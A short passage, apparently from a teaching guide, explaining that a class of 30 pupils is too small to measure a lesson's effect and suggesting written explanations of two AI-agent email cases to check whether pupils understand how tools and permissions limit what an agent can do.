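A class of 30 pupils is too small for this experiment. If a teacher gave the lesson to half the class, she could reliably detect only a huge effect, such as a rise from 28% to about 75%. She can still ask each pupil to explain the two email cases in writing, and set a new pair a few weeks later. If a pupil writes that the agent with no way to send email is dangerous "because nobody understands AI", the teacher will know to go back over what tools and permissions do.
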